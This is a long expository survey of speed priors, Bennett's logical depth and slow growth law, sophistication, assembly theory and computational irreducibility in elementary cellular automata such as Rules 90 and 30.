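No approximation of S_Kt can run in polynomial time on every string. To prove this, Filan and colleagues assume that one does and use it to build a sequence that it always predicts incorrectly. At each position, they compute the approximate probabilities of 0 and 1 and write down the less likely bit. If the probabilities are equal, the predictor guesses 0 and they write 1.

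The predictor is wrong about every bit, so it makes n errors in the first n bits. But we produced each bit by running a polynomial-time algorithm, so the whole sequence is computable in polynomial time. The loss bound, which also holds for a close approximation of S_Kt, allows the predictor only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence. This is a contradiction, so the assumption is false.

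The proof for S_Fast uses the same kind of sequence. If a sequence is computable in polynomial time, the gaps between 1 and the probability S_Fast gives the correct next bit add up to only about log n over the first n bits. On the sequence we built to make S_Fast predict badly, each gap is about 1/2 or more, so the total grows in proportion to n.

Here, as in the proof that M is uncomputable, a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in some class cannot belong to that class. The Alignment Forum post *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* proves a related limit for any order of running time f(n). A predictor that runs in O(f(n)) time cannot in general come within a constant factor of the probability that every other O(f(n)) predictor gives to the true sequence.

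The argument requires no unproven assumption, unlike the results on one-way functions, but it proves less. For each supposed fast approximation, it produces one sequence that takes longer to compute than the approximation itself. It therefore doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that predicts every sequence computable within some smaller polynomial bound.

Vladimir Vovk had already described a predictor of this kind in 1989. As Filan and colleagues explain, Vovk fixes two functions, α and γ, in advance. The predictor covers every source whose probability for an n-bit string can be computed in γ(n) steps from the first α(n) bits of some program. The program may be infinitely long, so the computation can use more of it as the data grow.

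If α is logarithmic, γ is polynomial and both are easy to compute, a single polynomial-time predictor works for all these sources. With α(n) = 3 log n, for example, there are about n³ possible program beginnings, which is a billion at n = 1,000, compared with 2^1000 if α(n) were n.

Vovk's predictor has no guarantee for a source that takes longer than γ allows. If we choose γ(n) = n³, it may fail on a source that needs n⁴ steps. S_Kt covers all polynomial bounds at once, which is why Filan and colleagues consider it more general. But the adversarial sequence shows that no polynomial-time predictor can do the same, so predicting in polynomial time requires choosing a bound. With Hirahara and Nanashima's later family of polynomial-time predictors, we also have to choose a member powerful enough for the data.

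Filan and colleagues left open whether the loss bounds can be improved and how much time it takes to compute the priors. Their impossibility proof rules out only polynomial time, while the best method they found for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. They also suggested averaging over probability distributions directly, with less weight on those that take longer to compute. Their proof of the loss bounds also works for such a mixture if the distributions are computable in polynomial time, but they did not determine how long the mixture would take to compute.

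## Bennett's logical depth and the slow growth law

Kt and the speed priors combine program length and running time in a single number. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, kept the two separate because he wanted to measure how organized an object is. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this, since it is low for a string of zeros and highest for coin flips, and neither is organized. An intermediate value doesn't indicate organization either, because a DNA sequence has one, but so does a string of half a million coin flips followed by half a million zeros.

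Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient solution. Adding one bacterium barely changes the flask's free energy (the energy available to do work) but greatly increases its organization. When the bacterium multiplies, the free energy drops sharply but the organization hardly changes. The second law of thermodynamics would even allow the nutrient to turn into bacteria without a seed. Bennett wanted a measure of organization with its own law, under which organization can't grow quickly except with low probability.

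Bennett's measure, logical depth, is the computing time it takes to produce an object from a nearly shortest description. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, trace the idea to the 1970s. Chaitin first reported it in print in 1977, quoting a manuscript in which Bennett called a deep structure "superficially random but subtly redundant". In 1979, Leonard Adleman gave the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 as an example. The number 2^136 + 1 is easy to compute from a short description, and a random number of that size has no short description. The prime factor also has a short description, but computing it from that description requires factoring. Bennett published his full account in 1988, in a book marking fifty years of universal Turing machines.

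### From the shortest program to a significance level

Bennett's first candidate for the depth of x was the running time of its shortest program. This definition is unstable when a much faster program is only slightly longer. Suppose the shortest program has 900 bits and runs for 10^30 steps, while a 901-bit program prints x in a million steps. The depth is then 10^30. On another universal machine, the slow program might need two extra bits and the fast one none, and the depth would fall to a million. Even some coin-flip strings would count as extremely deep, because they happen to have a very slow program that is a few bits shorter than the program that stores them.

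Bennett therefore considered allowing s extra bits, where s is the significance level:

depth_s(x) = min { t(p) : U(p) = x and l(p) ≤ K(x) + s }.

Here t(p) is the running time of p. At level 20, the 901-bit program counts, so the depth is a million steps. If a string is still deep at level 20, each fast program for it is more than 20 bits longer than the shortest program, so its weight is less than a millionth of the shortest program's. The depth can still jump, but at a different level. If the fast program had 921 bits, the depth would be 10^30 at level 20 and a million at level 21. A depth therefore means little without its significance level, and the clearest examples of deep strings are deep over a wide range of levels.

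This version also leaves out the number of programs that produce x. Suppose x has one slow program of 100 bits and 2^50 fast programs of 150 bits each. The fast programs have a total weight of 2^50 · 2^−150 = 2^−100, the same as the slow one, yet none of them counts at level 20. A time-bounded coding theorem would let us replace them with one short, fast program, but nobody has proved such a theorem for K^t unconditionally.

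Bennett's final definition depends on how compressible each program is. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program p that prints it in fewer than d steps has K(p) ≤ l(p) − s. Every fast program for the string then contains at least s bits of redundancy. In the example above, most of the 150-bit programs are nearly incompressible, so x is shallow. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A program that stores all the zeros would not make the string shallow, because that program compresses to almost nothing. Bennett regards each redundant bit as an ad hoc assumption, so he takes depth as evidence of a long past.

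A program within s bits of the shortest can't be compressed by much more than s bits, since the compressed version would give a program for x shorter than the shortest. So the final definition never makes a string deeper than the extra-bits version does, apart from a constant change in the significance level. Neither version converts running time into program length, whereas Kt counts each doubling of the running time as one extra bit.

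### Which of the test strings are deep

| String | A nearly shortest program | Its running time | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | a loop | about n | shallow |
| Binary digits of pi | a formula for pi | n times a small power of log n | shallow |
| Pseudorandom output | the generator and its seed | polynomial in n | shallow |
| Coin flips | the string itself | about n | shallow |
| Halting table | the number of programs that halt | above every computable function of n | deep |

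Any program needs about n steps to print n bits, so the zeros and the coin flips are as shallow as possible. With the fastest known methods, the digits of pi are only slightly deeper than the zeros. Bennett nevertheless lists them alongside the human body as things that show evidence of a nontrivial history, in a passage of his 1988 chapter that Semenov and colleagues quote.

The pseudorandom string's depth is at most about the running time of its generator. Finding the seed may be infeasible, in which case Bennett calls the string cryptic, but depth measures only the time the short program takes to produce the string. A slow generator can still produce moderately deep strings. Ball and Guan's generator takes time T, and under their assumption, almost certainly no program much shorter than the output can produce it within a smaller time limit t. The output's depth is therefore between t and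 T at suitable significance levels.

The halting table's K is only on the order of log n, but under any computable time limit its K^t is n up to logarithmic factors. So the table is deep even at significance levels of nearly n. Unlike K or Kt, depth distinguishes the table from both the zeros and the coin flips.

### The halting table and Chaitin's Ω

About log n bits of Chaitin's Ω, the universal machine's halting probability, are enough to fill in a halting table with n entries. We can use the first m bits to find which programs of up to m bits halt. We run all programs in parallel and add up the weights 2^(−l(p)) of those that have halted, until the total reaches the number that the m bits represent. If another program of at most m bits later halted, it would add at least 2^(−m) and push the total above Ω, so none of the remaining programs of that length ever halts.

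But the bits of Ω are incompressible, so a program that stores the first m of them is nearly the shortest possible. It prints them in about m steps, which makes Ω shallow. The long computation comes afterwards, when we use Ω to work out the table. Bennett calls an object ambitious if it starts a computer on a long but finite computation. An ambitious object contains no evidence that anyone has carried out the computation. The short program for the halting table is also ambitious and just as shallow as Ω.

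Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, compare how useful such sequences are to a computer that must finish in polynomial time. If it can look up entries in the halting table, it can solve every decidable yes-or-no problem. For any input, it writes a program that halts exactly when the answer is yes, then looks up that program's entry. With an algorithmically random sequence such as Ω, it can solve only the decidable problems in BPP, which it could already solve with ordinary coin flips.

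Juedes and colleagues also prove that a sequence must be deep if it helps solve more than a negligible share of all decidable problems within one fixed computable time limit, which is a much weaker form of usefulness. This supports Bennett's view that the halting table is useful because of its depth rather than the amount of information it contains, which is far less than in a random sequence of the same length.

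### The slow growth law

Bennett's slow growth law states that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast process with coin flips can do so only with small probability. The deterministic case for finite strings has a short proof.

Suppose a program q turns x into y in T steps. Let p be a program that prints x in d steps and can be compressed by fewer than s bits. If d is small, x is shallow at level s.

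1. Let r be the program that runs p and then applies q to the result. It prints y in about d + T steps, and its length is l(p) + l(q) plus a constant.
2. A short description of r is also a short description of p, since we can read p off from r. So K(r) is at least K(p) minus a constant, which is more than l(p) − s minus a constant.
3. Subtracting, l(r) − K(r) is less than s + l(q) plus a constant.

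So r is a program for y that takes about d + T steps and can be compressed by less than s + l(q) bits, apart from a constant. At that significance level, y has depth at most about d + T.

For example, suppose q is 1,000 bits long and runs for a million steps, and y has depth 10^15 at level 5,000. Then x must have had depth at least 10^15 − 10^6 at a level of about 4,000. The level has to drop by the length of q because q could contain a deep string and print it.

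The proof also shows why Bennett needed his final definition. Suppose x includes a million coin flips that q deletes. Then r is about a million bits longer than the shortest program for y, so it would not count under the extra-bits version. It does count under the final definition, because it is still nearly incompressible.

If the process flips coins, we can treat the flips as part of q. Subtracting the full length of q would make the bound useless for a process with a million flips. But coin flips are almost always incompressible, even given p. The probability that they make r compressible by k further bits is at most about 2^−k. So if we raise the significance level by 30 bits, the chance that y is much deeper than x falls to about one in a billion. In the exceptions, the flips happen to produce part of a deep string.

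Two strings can each be shallow but form a deep pair. For example, suppose we flip the bits of a random n-bit string wherever a deep string of the same length has a 1. The result also looks like coin flips, so it and the original random string are each shallow. Comparing them bit by bit recovers the deep string in about n steps. This is consistent with the slow growth law because the input is the pair, which is deep.

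### The law for infinite sequences

An infinite sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t, the difference K^t − K for its first n bits grows without bound as n increases. Bennett proved that the infinite halting table is strongly deep and that no computable or random sequence is. For infinite sequences, the slow growth law applies to procedures that finish each output bit within a computable time limit, whatever sequence they read. If such a procedure turns X into a strongly deep sequence Y, then X is also strongly deep. Since Ω is shallow, no such procedure can extract the halting table from it.

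Bienvenu and Porter prove this in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) by comparing probabilities. Let m(x) be the probability that the universal machine, given coin flips as input, prints exactly x and halts. By the coding theorem, m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. A sequence is strongly deep if and only if, for every computable distribution P, the ratio m(x)/P(x) grows without bound as x ranges over longer and longer prefixes of the sequence.

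Let F be the function that turns each beginning of X into a beginning of Y. Because of the time limit, only finitely many inputs lead to any given output, and we can list them. For any computable distribution P on the inputs, let Q(y) be the total probability of the inputs that F turns into y. We can now define new weights for the inputs:

m′(x) = P(x) · m(F(x))/Q(F(x)).

The inputs that lead to y had a total probability of Q(y), so their new weights add up to m(y). All the weights together therefore sum to at most 1. We can also approximate them from below, as we can m itself. But m is at least a constant multiple of every set of weights with these two properties, so for some constant c > 0,

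m(x)/P(x) ≥ c · m(F(x))/Q(F(x)).

If Y is strongly deep, the right side grows without bound along the sequence because Q is computable, so the left side does too. Since P could be any computable distribution, X is strongly deep.

The slow growth law makes it easy to find more deep sequences. One example is a table of which programs halt on every input. We can quickly compute the halting table from this table, so this table is strongly deep. The same is true for any other property that depends only on what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do.

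Bienvenu and Porter also prove the stronger result that a program with an endless supply of coin flips has probability zero of printing a strongly deep sequence, even with no limit on its running time. The result depends on requiring depth for all computable time limits at once. For any single limit t and any fixed number of bits c, some program has a positive probability of printing a sequence for which K^t − K is at least c on all sufficiently long prefixes.

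### How depth depends on the machine

The slowdown from switching universal machines changes a string's depth, and the compiler's length shifts the significance level. If the compiler has 1,000 bits, a string's depth at level 50 on one machine may be a poor guide to its depth at level 50 on another. The halting table avoids this problem because it is deep at significance levels that grow almost in proportion to n. Strong depth is the same on all ordinary universal machines, because its definition covers every computable time limit and requires the difference to exceed every constant.

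Semenov and colleagues suggest that machine dependence may be one reason why Kolmogorov never published the study of K^t he promised in 1965. They describe a much coarser time scale based on B(k), the longest running time of any halting program of at most k bits. We can then plot K^t(x) against k, with the time limit t set to B(k). Changing the machine hardly affects this curve, but B(k) grows so fast that a microsecond and the age of the universe are indistinguishable on it except at very small k.

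Actual depths are also hard to establish. To prove that a string is d-deep, we can run every program for d steps and find a sufficiently short description of each program that prints the string, but this takes exponential effort. To prove that it is shallow, we would have to show that some fast program for printing it is nearly incompressible, and there is no general way to do that. Nobody has proved that any system generates more depth than a polynomial in the memory it uses, because that would require showing that some problems solvable with polynomial memory take more than polynomial time, which is an open question.

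### Depth with limited memory or time

Bennett's depth compares programs that have a computable time limit with programs that have none. We can avoid relying on the uncomputable K by comparing two limited kinds of machine instead. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues proposed several polynomial-time versions, but some need unproven assumptions to show that deep sequences exist, and not all obey a slow growth law. Doty and Moser's *Feasible Depth* later defined two versions that avoid both problems.

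Finite-state depth limits the memory of the machine that produces a sequence. A finite-state transducer is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one bit at a time and writes some output after each bit. Let D^k(x) be the length of the shortest input from which some transducer with a description of at most k bits produces x. A sequence is finite-state deep if there is some fraction α > 0 such that every k has a larger k′ for which, for infinitely many n, D^k′ is at least αn bits smaller than D^k on the first n bits of the sequence. Sequences that small transducers can compress to almost nothing are shallow. So are sequences in which all blocks of the same length occur equally often, because no transducer can compress them.

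Doty and Moser construct a deep sequence in stages, returning to each k infinitely often. At each stage for k, they choose a long string that transducers of size k can barely compress, and repeat it until the copies are twelve times as long as everything before them. A larger transducer with the string built in can print each copy after reading a single bit, so it saves at least a quarter of the total length.

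The slow growth law holds for finite-state depth if the process is a finite-state transducer that loses no information. Another transducer can then undo the process, apart from a few bits at the end, and combining either transducer with a decompressor adds only a constant to the decompressor's size. Because the process is reversible, it can't make a deep sequence shallow either. This law is much narrower than Bennett's, which also covers processes that throw away most of their input.

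Doty and Moser's polynomial-time depth is based on prediction. A predictor receives a position n and gives a probability for the nth bit, in time polynomial in n and without seeing the earlier bits. We measure its success by the money a gambler would have after betting on its predictions. A sequence is deep if there is a constant a > 0 such that, for every predictor, betting on some other predictor would leave the gambler with at least a·log n times as much money after n bits, for infinitely many n. If some predictor gets every bit right, no other predictor can do better, so the sequence is shallow.

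The standard example of a deep sequence is a time-limited halting table. It records which inputs each program on a list accepts, where each program has a different i and runs in 2^(im) steps on inputs of length m. Doty and Moser prove, without any unproven assumption, that this sequence is deep. Their slow growth law covers processes that copy selected bits of the source in their original order, without combining them. The nth output bit must come from a position no later than a fixed power of n.

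Moser (2010), in *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings*, objects that these predictors can't use the earlier bits of the sequence. He replaces them with compression methods that can, and again proves that deep sequences exist without relying on unproven assumptions. The slow growth law holds for this notion of depth when the process runs in polynomial time, changes the length of the first n bits by at most a multiple of log n, and never maps two different inputs to the same output.

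Moser gives the example of a table that marks every string x whose Kt is at least l(x) + log l(x), where l(x) is the length of x. The marked strings are random in Levin's sense and individually shallow, but the table is deep when depth is measured by comparing polynomial-time compression with linear-time compression. Suppose a linear-time method could recover the table for all strings of up to j bits from only (log j)/3 bits. A program could then use it to find the first marked string of j bits in about 2^(j+1) steps, so the Kt of that string would be at most j + (log j)/3 plus a constant. For large j, this is less than j + log j, the minimum for a marked string, so no such method exists. A polynomial-time method can compute the table directly, because running all the relevant programs takes time polynomial in the table's length.

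## Inferring a long history from a deep object

Bennett measured depth because he thought a deep object was evidence about its past. Every program that prints an object x is a possible explanation of how x arose. Suppose the shortest one has 1,000 bits and runs for 10^15 steps, while every program that finishes within a million steps has at least 1,050 bits. A machine fed with coin flips runs the slow program with probability 2^−1000 and any particular fast one with probability at most 2^−1050. For x to have arisen quickly, 50 extra coin flips would have had to come out right, which happens about once in 10^15 tries. So x was probably produced by a long computation.

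Because x may also have a great many fast programs, Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, compares total probabilities. Let P_t(x) be the probability that the machine prints x and halts within t steps, and P(x) the same probability without the limit. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x)/P(x) < 2^(−b).

At b = 20, fast programs contribute less than a millionth of the probability of x, so Bennett rejects a quick origin as less likely than tossing twenty tails in a row. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that randomly chosen programs are a fair sample of the processes that could have produced x.

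### Age, equilibrium and false evidence

Depth is measured in computing steps, not years, so an old object can be shallow. Bennett gives the example of an old rock whose isotopes show when it solidified. If a computer can simulate the aging quickly, the rock is shallow, because its history was long but uneventful.

Depth is evidence of a long history, but we can't infer a short history from shallowness, because the traces of a long and eventful history can disappear. Bennett's (2019) lecture *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* considers a reversible cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates at each step. Its states grow deeper at first, but after a random time comparable to the time it needs to return to its starting state, a typical n-bit state is shallow again. To reproduce that state by rerunning its history, a program would have to specify the exact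 number of steps, which takes about n bits, and printing the state directly takes no more.

Thermal fluctuations are the most serious exception. If the universe ends in an equilibrium that lasts forever, even a coincidence with probability 2^−s will happen infinitely often. Fluctuations that look like the products of a long history will then vastly outnumber the real products. Bennett says that anyone in such a universe must postulate, without support from observation, that they live unusually early in it. Inferring a long history from depth depends on the same postulate.

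### A table of pi and a genome

Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, imagine a walker who finds a million binary digits of pi carved on a tree trunk. The chance that coin flips would give these digits is 2^−1,000,000, so the walker should conclude that somebody, or some physical mechanism, computed them. This inference is good, but it doesn't establish a long history, because the digits of pi are shallow. The carving would look the same whether someone spent years working out the digits by hand or copied them from a laptop.

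Bennett suggests the second million digits as a better candidate, since the obvious program has to compute the first million and discard them, but he adds that nobody has proved them deep. The known fast methods compute two million digits nearly as quickly as one million, so the second million can't be much deeper than the first.

Bennett once picked up a beer-can tab outside a hotel and remarked that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer, because the tab is so implausible without a civilization. The same reasoning applies to a printed table of pi if we count the paper and ink as well as the digits, whatever those digits are.

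Bennett's main example was DNA. Semenov and colleagues report that, in the manuscript Chaitin quoted in 1977, Bennett claimed that the most probable explanation of a natural DNA sequence is "an extremely long evolutionary process". Much of a genome is irrelevant to this claim. Proteins that do the same job in different species can differ by several percent, and Bennett calls such arbitrary choices frozen accidents. They account for most of a genome's K, but they have to come from coin flips under any hypothesis, so they cancel when we compare a fast hypothesis with a slow one.

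The part of the genome that natural selection determined can favor a long history. Suppose selection fixed 1,000 bases and no quick rule predicts them. A fast program has to store them, at two bits each, whereas a simulation of evolution could produce them without storing them. The simulation saves 2,000 bits, minus whatever it needs to describe the chemistry and environment in which the genome evolved. For a real genome, nobody knows how many bits would be saved or how many that description would need. The claim is plausible because organisms have far more than 1,000 bases that matter to their survival, but it remains a conjecture about which programs exist.

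### Testing the steps

No general method can settle such conjectures, because depth is uncomputable. Bennett accepts this as a normal feature of science, but points out that when we know the cause, we can at least put an upper bound on the depth of its effects. If a computer can simulate a process in t steps, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the result is much deeper than t. Lower bounds are harder to prove, because they require showing that no equally simple cause could have produced the same result faster.

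A deep object shows that a long computation took place somewhere in its ancestry, but the object itself may have been copied quickly. A photocopier reproduces a deep text in seconds, and a bacterium copies its genome in less than a day. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* notes that replication hardly changes depth, while noise lowers its significance.

The number of steps also depends on whether the computer works serially or in parallel. When Seth Lloyd asked whether the beer-can tab was as complex as the civilization behind it, Bennett replied that the answer depended partly on the machine. A parallel machine can simulate everything in a civilization at once, so likely byproducts of making beer cans add nothing to the depth. A serial machine has to simulate them one at a time, which takes more steps.

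The choice of universal machine is a more basic problem. Bennett says that depth is reasonably robust only for strings longer than a few thousand bits, and Murray Gell-Mann objected that for shorter descriptions we have to fix the language and the level of detail in advance. Andreas Albrecht asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett answered that a computer with the genome built in isn't simple, and that switching to it changes complexities only by a constant, the information content of the genome. But for the depth of the genome itself, that constant is as large as the quantity in question. The inference therefore depends on a judgment about which machines are simple, and that judgment doesn't follow from the invariance theorem.

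### The charge for a long history

Bennett's argument weights programs by length alone. A speed prior also reduces the weight of the long history because it is long. Under S_Kt, which divides 2^(−l) by the running time, a program of T steps outweighs one that is s bits longer and takes d steps only if

s > log T − log d.

In the example at the start, s is 50, T is 10^15 and d is a million. The right side is about 30, so the slow program is still favored, but by a factor of about a million instead of 10^15.

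The table shows the value, in bits, that s must exceed when the quick origin takes negligible time. Four billion years is about 1.3 × 10^17 seconds, and 10^120 is Lloyd's estimate of the maximum number of operations the universe could have performed so far.

| History | S_Kt | S_Kt if the machine squares running times | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four billion years, one step per second | 57 | 114 | 28 |
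| The same, with 10^30 processes simulated one at a time | 156 | 313 | 78 |
| 10^120 operations | 399 | 797 | 199 |

S_Fast requires only half as much as S_Kt because it counts program length twice. It is therefore kinder to long histories, despite its name.

These penalties are small compared with a genome. 399 bits is about the information in 200 bases, so if selection saved even a simulated evolution a few thousand bits overall, the inference would hold for any history that fits into the observable universe. It would fail for objects that carry only weak evidence of their past. For Bennett, an object with s = 40 is strong evidence of a four-billion-year history, at odds of about a trillion to one, but under S_Kt, with one step per second, the odds are more than 100,000 to one against that history.

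S_Kt also limits how long a history we can infer from an object of a given size. The penalty for printing an n-bit string directly is little more than n bits, so a history of much more than 2^n steps always has a larger penalty. The halting table is therefore no evidence of a long computation under S_Kt, even though it is the deepest of the five test strings. The explanation with the smallest penalty is that somebody wrote down the entries.

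Bennett's construction of a provably deep string fails for the same reason. The string is the first N-bit string that programs running for fewer than 2^N steps print with a total probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist, because there are too many N-bit strings for all of them to reach that probability. This description takes about log N + c bits, where c is the length of the search program, so the string is 2^N-deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence. For N = 10,000 and c = 1,000, the confidence is nearly 4,000 bits. But the search takes a doubly exponential number of steps, so under S_Kt its running time adds a penalty in bits that is exponential in N, far more than the roughly 10,000 bits needed to print the string directly.

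Bennett considers it an advantage that depth sets no fixed relation between the strength of the evidence and the amount of computation it points to. He argues that a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution. S_Kt does set such a relation. For fossils the disagreement is mostly theoretical, because the penalty for any physical history is at most a few hundred bits on an ordinary machine, but it matters a great deal for mathematical objects like the halting table.

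### Computational depth and sophistication

Antunes, Fortnow and others proposed measuring the evidence directly. Their computational depth, as Semenov and colleagues quote it, is

D^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x),

the number of extra bits that a description needs if it has to work within time t. This is the s of the simple version of Bennett's argument, with t as the longest running time that counts as quick. It stays in bits, so we can compare it with a time penalty. Suppose Ball and Guan's generator takes 10^18 steps to print a million bits from a seed of 1,000 bits. Under their assumption, D^t is almost certainly close to a million for a smaller limit t, while S_Kt charges the slow computation only 60 bits. Such a string would be good evidence of a long computation under either prior.

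Moshe Koppel's sophistication measures the amount of structure in an object instead of the time it took to produce. We describe x in two parts, a program P that halts on every input and an input d from which P prints x. The sophistication of x at significance level c is the length of the shortest P for which P and d together are at most c bits longer than K(x). For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads two times in three, P can list all sequences with the right number of heads, and d gives the position of x in the list. P needs about 20 bits plus a constant, and d needs about 918,000. This sequence has low sophistication, as do fair coin flips and a string of zeros.

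Sophistication is measured in bits and logical depth in steps, but Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) proved in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that the two nearly coincide after a change of scale. They replace a depth of T steps with the length of the shortest program that halts after at least T steps, which is an inverse of the busy beaver function. For a string of length n, the rescaled depth and the sophistication then agree up to a multiple of log n, if the significance level may also shift by that much.

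The easier half of the proof shows that the rescaled depth can't be much greater than the sophistication. Given P and the length of d, we can run P on every input of that length and record the longest time it takes. A program not much longer than P therefore runs at least as long as P needs to print x. The other half is harder because a two-part description that stored both a time limit and the original program could be too long to qualify.

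The busy beaver scale is too coarse for physical history. A Turing machine with a 56-bit table can run for far more than 10^120 steps, so every history that fits into the universe so far has a rescaled length of at most 56 bits plus a constant. For a million-bit string, the theorem's error is some multiple of 20 bits. The theorem gives little information even about the halting table, because the table's K is only on the order of log n. Strings with high sophistication have nearly as many bits of structure as their length allows, and they encode the halting problem for shorter programs.

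Sophistication is also unstable. Antunes and colleagues show that for infinitely many strings, raising the significance level from c to c plus a multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) shows that depth and sophistication can also differ when the computer has access to extra information. The rescaled depth of a pair (x, y) is roughly the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y given x, so pairing a string with a copy of itself leaves the depth unchanged. Sophistication obeys a similar rule only with a correction for the information x contains about the halting problem.

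Bennett also considered measuring organization by the information that distant parts of an object share, but this measure can't indicate a long history because it has no slow growth law. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal share its whole genome, including more than a hundred million bits of frozen accidents. But smashing glass with a hammer also quickly creates a lot of shared information, because the random fracture surfaces match.

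### Evolution and cosmic history

Delahaye and Vidal propose depth as a measure of how complexity has grown since the Big Bang. Researchers in big history, the field that studies this growth, mostly use the rate at which a system takes up energy per unit of mass. Delahaye and Vidal object that systems can waste energy, and that each generation of computers does more with less of it. They treat memory as the important factor. A water molecule is like any other and keeps no record of its past, whereas DNA, nervous systems, writing and computers store earlier results that later processes can build on.

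Delahaye and Vidal accept that depth is a static measure. A body has almost the same depth just after death as just before, since depth reflects its history and not what it can do. But their proposal doesn't include a way to measure depth in nature. For simulations, they cite a method by Cédric Gaucherel, which finds the shortest program that models a system and then times it. We can't treat the running time as the system's depth unless we know that the program is nearly the shortest and that no comparable program is faster. *Defining Pathway Assembly and Exploring its Applications* reports that more detailed versions of Daisyworld, a simple ecological model, had deeper outputs, but more detailed models also take longer to run.

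Lloyd and Heinz Pagels tried to make depth more physical in 1988 by defining thermodynamic depth by the entropy produced during a system's actual evolution. Bennett pointed out that an igneous rock would then be deep, because its formation dissipated a lot of energy, even though a short computation can reproduce its state. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* (Crutchfield and Shalizi, 1998) calls the measure appealing but flawed, because it depends on which macroscopic states we distinguish. Logical depth has a milder form of this problem, since someone has to decide how finely to describe a fossil before a program can print that description.

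For molecules, researchers can count simpler operations. *The evolution of complexity and the transition to biochemical life* (2024) defines a molecule's complexity as the smallest number of rewriting steps that produce it, by analogy with depth. In assembly theory, an object's assembly index is the number of joining steps needed to build it from elementary parts, reusing anything already built. According to *Metrology of Complexity* (2026), laboratories can estimate a molecule's index with mass spectrometry without first knowing its structure. In the theory, a high index together with many identical copies is evidence of selection.

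*Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) disputes this, arguing that the index amounts to a standard compression method. It also cites work on crystals that exceed the proposed threshold for life even though they can form without it. The index differs from depth in that joining steps can't use a formula, so a long stretch of pi has a high index, as does a string of coin flips. A high index alone therefore can't distinguish a long history from an accident, and the evidence for selection has to come from the number of copies. But copying can be fast, so many copies of a random molecule show that something copied it, not that it took long to evolve.

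## Computational irreducibility in cellular automata

Inferring a long history from an object assumes that a much shorter computation could not have produced it. In 1985, the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that even very simple systems often have no such shortcuts. He called a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its later states substantially faster than by running it step by step. He developed the idea at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002).

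Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 (dead) or 1 (live). All cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight output bits, and there are 2^8 = 256 rules. A rule's number is its list of outputs read in binary, from the output for 111 down to the output for 000. For example, the outputs of Rule 90 are 01011010, which is 90 in binary.

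A pattern that starts from one live cell can spread by one cell on each side at every step, so it is at most 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps. Simulating t steps takes about t² cell updates, or about a trillion (2^40) when t = 2^20.

### Rule 90 and its shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes live if exactly one of its neighbors is live. Each live cell in effect sends one copy of itself left and one right, and two copies that reach the same cell cancel. A cell is therefore live at step t if an odd number of t-step paths lead to it from the starting cell. A path that ends i cells to the right of the start must go right k = (t + i)/2 times, so there are C(t, k) such paths, where C(t, k) is the binomial coefficient. The cell's value is C(t, k) modulo 2, or 0 if t + i is odd.

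C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary position where k has a 1. For t = 5, or 101 in binary, C(5, 1) = 5 is odd because 1 is 001, and C(5, 2) = 10 is even because 2 is 010, which has a 1 where t has a 0. At step 2^20, about 20 digit comparisons replace a trillion updates.

The shortcut depends on cancellation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives the example of Rule 102, which adds each cell to its right neighbor modulo 2. After two steps, the middle cell appears in the sum twice and cancels. Repeated doubling shows that after t = 2^n steps, each cell is the sum of two starting cells t places apart. A machine that has to move along a tape to reach the second cell still needs about t steps, compared with about t²/2 cell updates for direct simulation, so the size of the saving depends on the machine.

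Some rules that don't use this simple addition also have shortcuts. Rule 60 adds each cell to its left neighbor, and Rule 188 differs from it in only one of eight outputs. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram finds the value of any cell at step t of either pattern in about log t steps, by running another automaton on the digits of the cell's position.

### What is known about Rule 30

Rule 30 gives a cell its left neighbor's value if the cell and its right neighbor are both 0, and the opposite value otherwise. If the three cells, from left to right, are p, q and r, the new value is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Dropping the term qr would give Rule 150, which has a shortcut like Rule 90's. Under Rule 30, the column below a single live cell looks random. Wolfram recalls on Wolfram Science, the book's website, that failing to find a shortcut for Rule 30 first suggested the idea of irreducibility.

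Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this center column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. The last question is about irreducibility. Wolfram expects the answer to be yes, but he also expects that there is a faster method than direct simulation, which takes n² updates.

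The most progress has been on periodicity. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column can become periodic. For adjacent columns, we can show this by working out the columns from right to left. A cell's value, its right neighbor's value and its own next value together determine its left neighbor, so two adjacent columns determine every column to their left. If both repeated with period p from step T on, all the columns to their left would too. But a column d cells to the left of the start is 0 until step d, when it becomes 1. If d is larger than T + p, the column is 0 for a full period after step T, so it would have to stay at 0 forever, which is a contradiction.

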